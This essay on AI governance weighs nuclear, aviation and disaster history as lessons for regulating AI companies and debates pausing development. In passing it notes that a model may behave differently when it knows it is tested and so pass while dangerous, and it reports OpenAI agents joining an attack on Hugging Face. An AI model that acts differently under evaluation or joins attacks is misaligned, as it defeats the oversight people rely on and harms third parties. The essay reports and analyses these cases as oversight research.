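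Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down at all. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind the best American ones. By that estimate, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. One such delay seems tolerable, but the United States could not repeat it many times without an agreement with China or tighter limits on selling it advanced chips.

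Others think the danger is too close for pacing. Paul Christiano led AI safety at the American testing centre earlier in 2026 and had joined OpenAI's board by November. Speaking for himself, he said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. Mother Jones describes such short forecasts as outliers even among people who worry about AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Christiano wants a pause until security and methods of controlling AI are much better.

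Amodei thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He has not explained how the company would recognise that point. In September he wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, a much longer delay than Anthropic's own six weeks.

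## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

The historical cases show in detail how a safety institution can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or which reform would have prevented it. They apply best to AI where they concern people, such as managers under deadline pressure or regulators who depend on a company for facts. Lessons that depend on the machinery apply least, because nobody can test an AI model the way an inspector tests a boiler.

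### What a study of disasters leaves out

Suppose a historian studies ten disasters and finds that eight happened under a regulator with a dual mandate. This finding is less damning than it sounds, because he would get it in both of the countries in the next table, which uses invented numbers.

| Regulators | Had a disaster | Had none | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, dual mandate | 8 | 72 | 10% |
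| Country A, safety only | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Country B, dual mandate | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Country B, safety only | 2 | 78 | 2.5% |

A historian who studies only disasters can't distinguish country A, where most happen under dual mandates only because most regulators have one, from country B, where disasters are 16 times as common under a dual mandate. He would also need to count the regulators that had no disaster.

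Some institutions with dual mandates have had disasters and others have not, and the same is true of institutions without dual mandates. The Minerals Management Service had a dual mandate and a disaster. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a dual mandate but no disaster at a commercial plant. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 had no duty to promote steamboats, but the *Sultana* still blew up. Britain's offshore inspectorate is responsible only for safety and has had no disaster like Piper Alpha. These examples can't give a disaster rate for either kind of institution, because nobody picked them at random. Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies did include agencies without disasters, but he measured programme ratings, not accidents.

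Even a complete count could mislead, because governments may be more likely to promote a technology when it is new, and new technologies may be more dangerous whoever regulates them. Comparing the years before and after promotion was separated from regulation could also mislead, because separation often follows a disaster. The earlier period then includes at least one disaster, and the later period will probably look better even if the reform did nothing.

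A single case can still show how a dual mandate affected a decision. One AEC commissioner cited the agency's other duty as a reason to issue the Fermi permit without waiting for more evidence. That is good evidence that the dual mandate influenced the decision, but it doesn't show that such influence usually ends in disaster.

### Hindsight and uneven records

Investigators already know which warning came true, so it stands out from the others. If engineers write 200 serious warnings in ten years and one of them precedes a disaster, investigators will find that one, and the managers will seem to have missed an obvious danger. To judge the managers fairly, someone would have to look at the other 199 warnings as well.

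The dispute over emergency cooling shows how much the outcome affects the way people remember a warning. If a reactor had melted because emergency water never reached its core, people would now cite the small tests of 1970 as they cite the memos about *Challenger*'s O-rings. Instead, larger tests were reassuring. The AEC was still wrong to hide the results of the small tests, but the people who gave the warning could not have known whether later evidence would support them.

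Failures also leave better records than successes. After a disaster, a commission can summon witnesses and publish hundreds of pages, while hardly anyone investigates a year without accidents. In the 1990s, French regulators dealt with the kind of corrosion that American regulators missed at Davis-Besse, but the detailed inquiries are about Davis-Besse.

Most of the cases are American, partly because Congress, courts and inspectors general can force American agencies to release documents. This American skew matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which answer to the same Congress and courts, than for Chinese developers or the EU's AI Office. Some of the cases also share staff and rules, so they are not fully independent. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited both from the Atomic Energy Commission.

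### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI, examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and make recommendations. These criteria probably tilt the selection towards works that favour the analogy, because a writer who thinks nuclear history is irrelevant to AI has little reason to study it closely and base recommendations on it.

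The works Hatz reviewed covered four subjects: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Only the last is about bodies like the NRC. Hatz found the works on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic that AI regulators could adapt methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

She identified three uses of the analogy that don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology. One is to borrow concepts. Some writers have adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.

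Another use of historical cases is to learn what to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the American atomic bomb project despite its heavy security. He concludes that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to keep rivals so far behind that safety work can wait until just before they build very powerful systems. The third use is to make bold ideas respectable. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities, so a similar proposal for AI would at least have a precedent.

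Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes very fast, and that governments disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that we can learn from such differences too, for example by seeing why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Hatz's reply works well for concepts and bold ideas, because neither claims that anything will succeed. It works less well for warnings such as Ord's, whose conclusion holds only if AI companies are about as easy to spy on as the bomb project was. Showing that they are requires evidence about AI companies. Hatz also repeats cautions from the works themselves, including that nobody can rerun history and that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

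### The International Atomic Energy Agency's two tasks

According to Rost, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most often cited model for international AI governance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that governments founded the agency in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit military use. Its inspectors check that countries are not secretly building nuclear facilities. The agency can't punish a country that breaks the rules, but its board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

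This dual mandate differs from the AEC's because promotion helps make control possible. Countries accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and Rost notes that this arrangement has lasted more than five decades. An agency that only inspected would have less to offer them. Similarly, the National Institutes of Health's power over laboratories working with recombinant DNA came from the grants it paid them.

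But civilian technology can help a country build weapons. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, Law and Ho (2023) ask what AI governance can learn from the agency's two tasks, and cite research on whether peaceful nuclear aid has helped spread weapons. Hatz counts them among the writers who think simply copying an existing institution would be inappropriate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) nevertheless proposes an international AI agency with a similar pair of tasks, monitoring AI and sharing its benefits. Countries without a leading AI company might accept monitoring in exchange for those benefits. It would be harder to offer anything to the United States or China, which already have the technology.

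Checking compliance would be even harder. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the same approach to work well. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, while AI capabilities offer nothing similar to count or detect. Supporters of the nuclear approach answer that developing advanced AI takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, which inspectors could look for. These checks could help find large training projects, but a count of chips doesn't show what a model can do, and once someone publishes a finished model, others can copy it without training one.

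Some critics add that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite governments. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, considers this account too simple in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the agency, and President Eisenhower proposed it partly to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks.

### Three accidents mapped onto AI companies

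Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the history of accidents directly to AI companies. They argue that these companies may drift towards disaster while following all their own safety procedures, through four mechanisms:

- Pressure to produce, so that people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger. Their example is *Challenger*.
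- False confidence from past success, also at NASA.
- Information that never reaches the people who could act on it, as at Three Mile Island.
- Overseers who lose their independence, as the aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX.

They find all four in AI companies, which compete to release models first, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, keep safety staff apart from product staff, and write and enforce their own rules.

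The mapping is plausible, but it shares the weakness of the historian's ten disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose the accidents for their detailed records and acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from railways to health care. The review was about applications of the idea, though, so it would naturally have gathered studies in which researchers had found the idea useful. A stronger test would include organisations that faced the same pressures without a disaster, such as the Navy's submarine programme.

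Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI failures are harder to measure than a burnt O-ring, and that AI companies talk about their risks much more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They acknowledge, too, that the evidence of drift, such as rewritten safety policies and the departure of safety researchers, would look much the same if the companies were instead learning and adapting.

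One way to tell learning from drift is to look at what prompts a company's policy changes. If a company is learning, it should change its policies when new safety information arrives. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitive events and the language should become more permissive. By this test, the exceptions that OpenAI added in 2025 and Anthropic added in 2026 look like drift, since both depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 look more like learning, because they followed incidents and signs of dangerous abilities. A handful of decisions at two companies can't settle the question, but researchers can keep adding to the record without waiting for a disaster.

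### Boilers, meat and red flags

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, by Keith Lindsey, argues that California's S.B. 1047, an AI bill the governor vetoed in 2024, repeated the mistakes of early laws on steamboats, food and cars. Like the Steamboat Act of 1838, the bill left important details for officials to fill in later.

His best comparison is with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, under which sellers had to list ingredients truthfully but could still claim that a useless medicine cured cancer. S.B. 1047 similarly regulated models by what went into them instead of what they could do. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released a few months after the veto, took by one estimate about 3% as many calculations, yet it beat leading models from a few months earlier on one test of general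 ability.

Lindsey also warns against excessive rules. Under Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, someone carrying a red flag had to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, which could go no faster than four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the law also applied to the much lighter cars that came later. Parliament didn't drop the flag and raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896.

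Taken separately, these examples might support opposite lessons, because the steamboat law of 1838 was too vague while the Red Flag Act was very precise. Lindsey sensibly proposes combining technical detail with regular updates. The evidence of harm is also thin. Many people have said that the Red Flag Act cost Britain its lead in making cars, but Lindsey admits in a footnote that it is "beyond the scope of this Note to prove that such sentiment is correct". In another footnote, he allows that the 1838 Act may have succeeded, since its stated aim was only "better" security.

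### The differences that matter

Some features of AI make correction harder than it was for earlier technologies, and others make it easier.

| Feature of AI | Earlier comparison | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies almost instantly | A reactor takes years to build | Harder, because a flaw can reach millions of users at once |
| Expertise sits in the companies | The AEC had its own laboratories | Harder, because outsiders struggle to check what they hear |
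| Systems change after release | The FAA certifies a particular aircraft design | Harder, because old test results stop applying |
| Tests may not reveal behaviour | A boiler can't tell when someone is testing it | Harder, because a model can pass and still be dangerous |
| Computers can log nearly every step | Boeing had no record that workers had removed the door plug | Easier, if someone reads the logs |
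| Updates can be fast | NASA stopped flying for a year to change the shuttle's fuel tank | Easier, if the developer still controls the model |

Copying can also help, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair every user's version at once, though it can't do this for a model whose files anyone can download. But copying also makes failures more alike. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that important institutions that rely on the same models may fail together. A shipyard that finds a bad pipe joint in one submarine can usually keep the others at sea while it checks them, whereas a faulty model may disrupt a hospital and a bank at the same time.

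The gap in expertise may matter most over time. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate advanced AI largely by building it, so outsiders fall further behind with each year of progress. They go too far in saying that only the companies build up this expertise, since the British institute has repeatedly found flaws in the companies' models. But its testers rely on access that the companies choose to give.

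Of these features, fast updates have the most potential to both help and harm. They can let an AI company repair a model in an afternoon, or change it just as quickly without analyzing how the new version could fail. Boeing made this mistake with software when it strengthened MCAS without a new failure analysis.

Logs are a clearer advantage for AI. Investigators could use them to estimate how many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, while investigators of a burst boiler had no such detailed record. Even so, OpenAI was slow to discover that the agents were its own.
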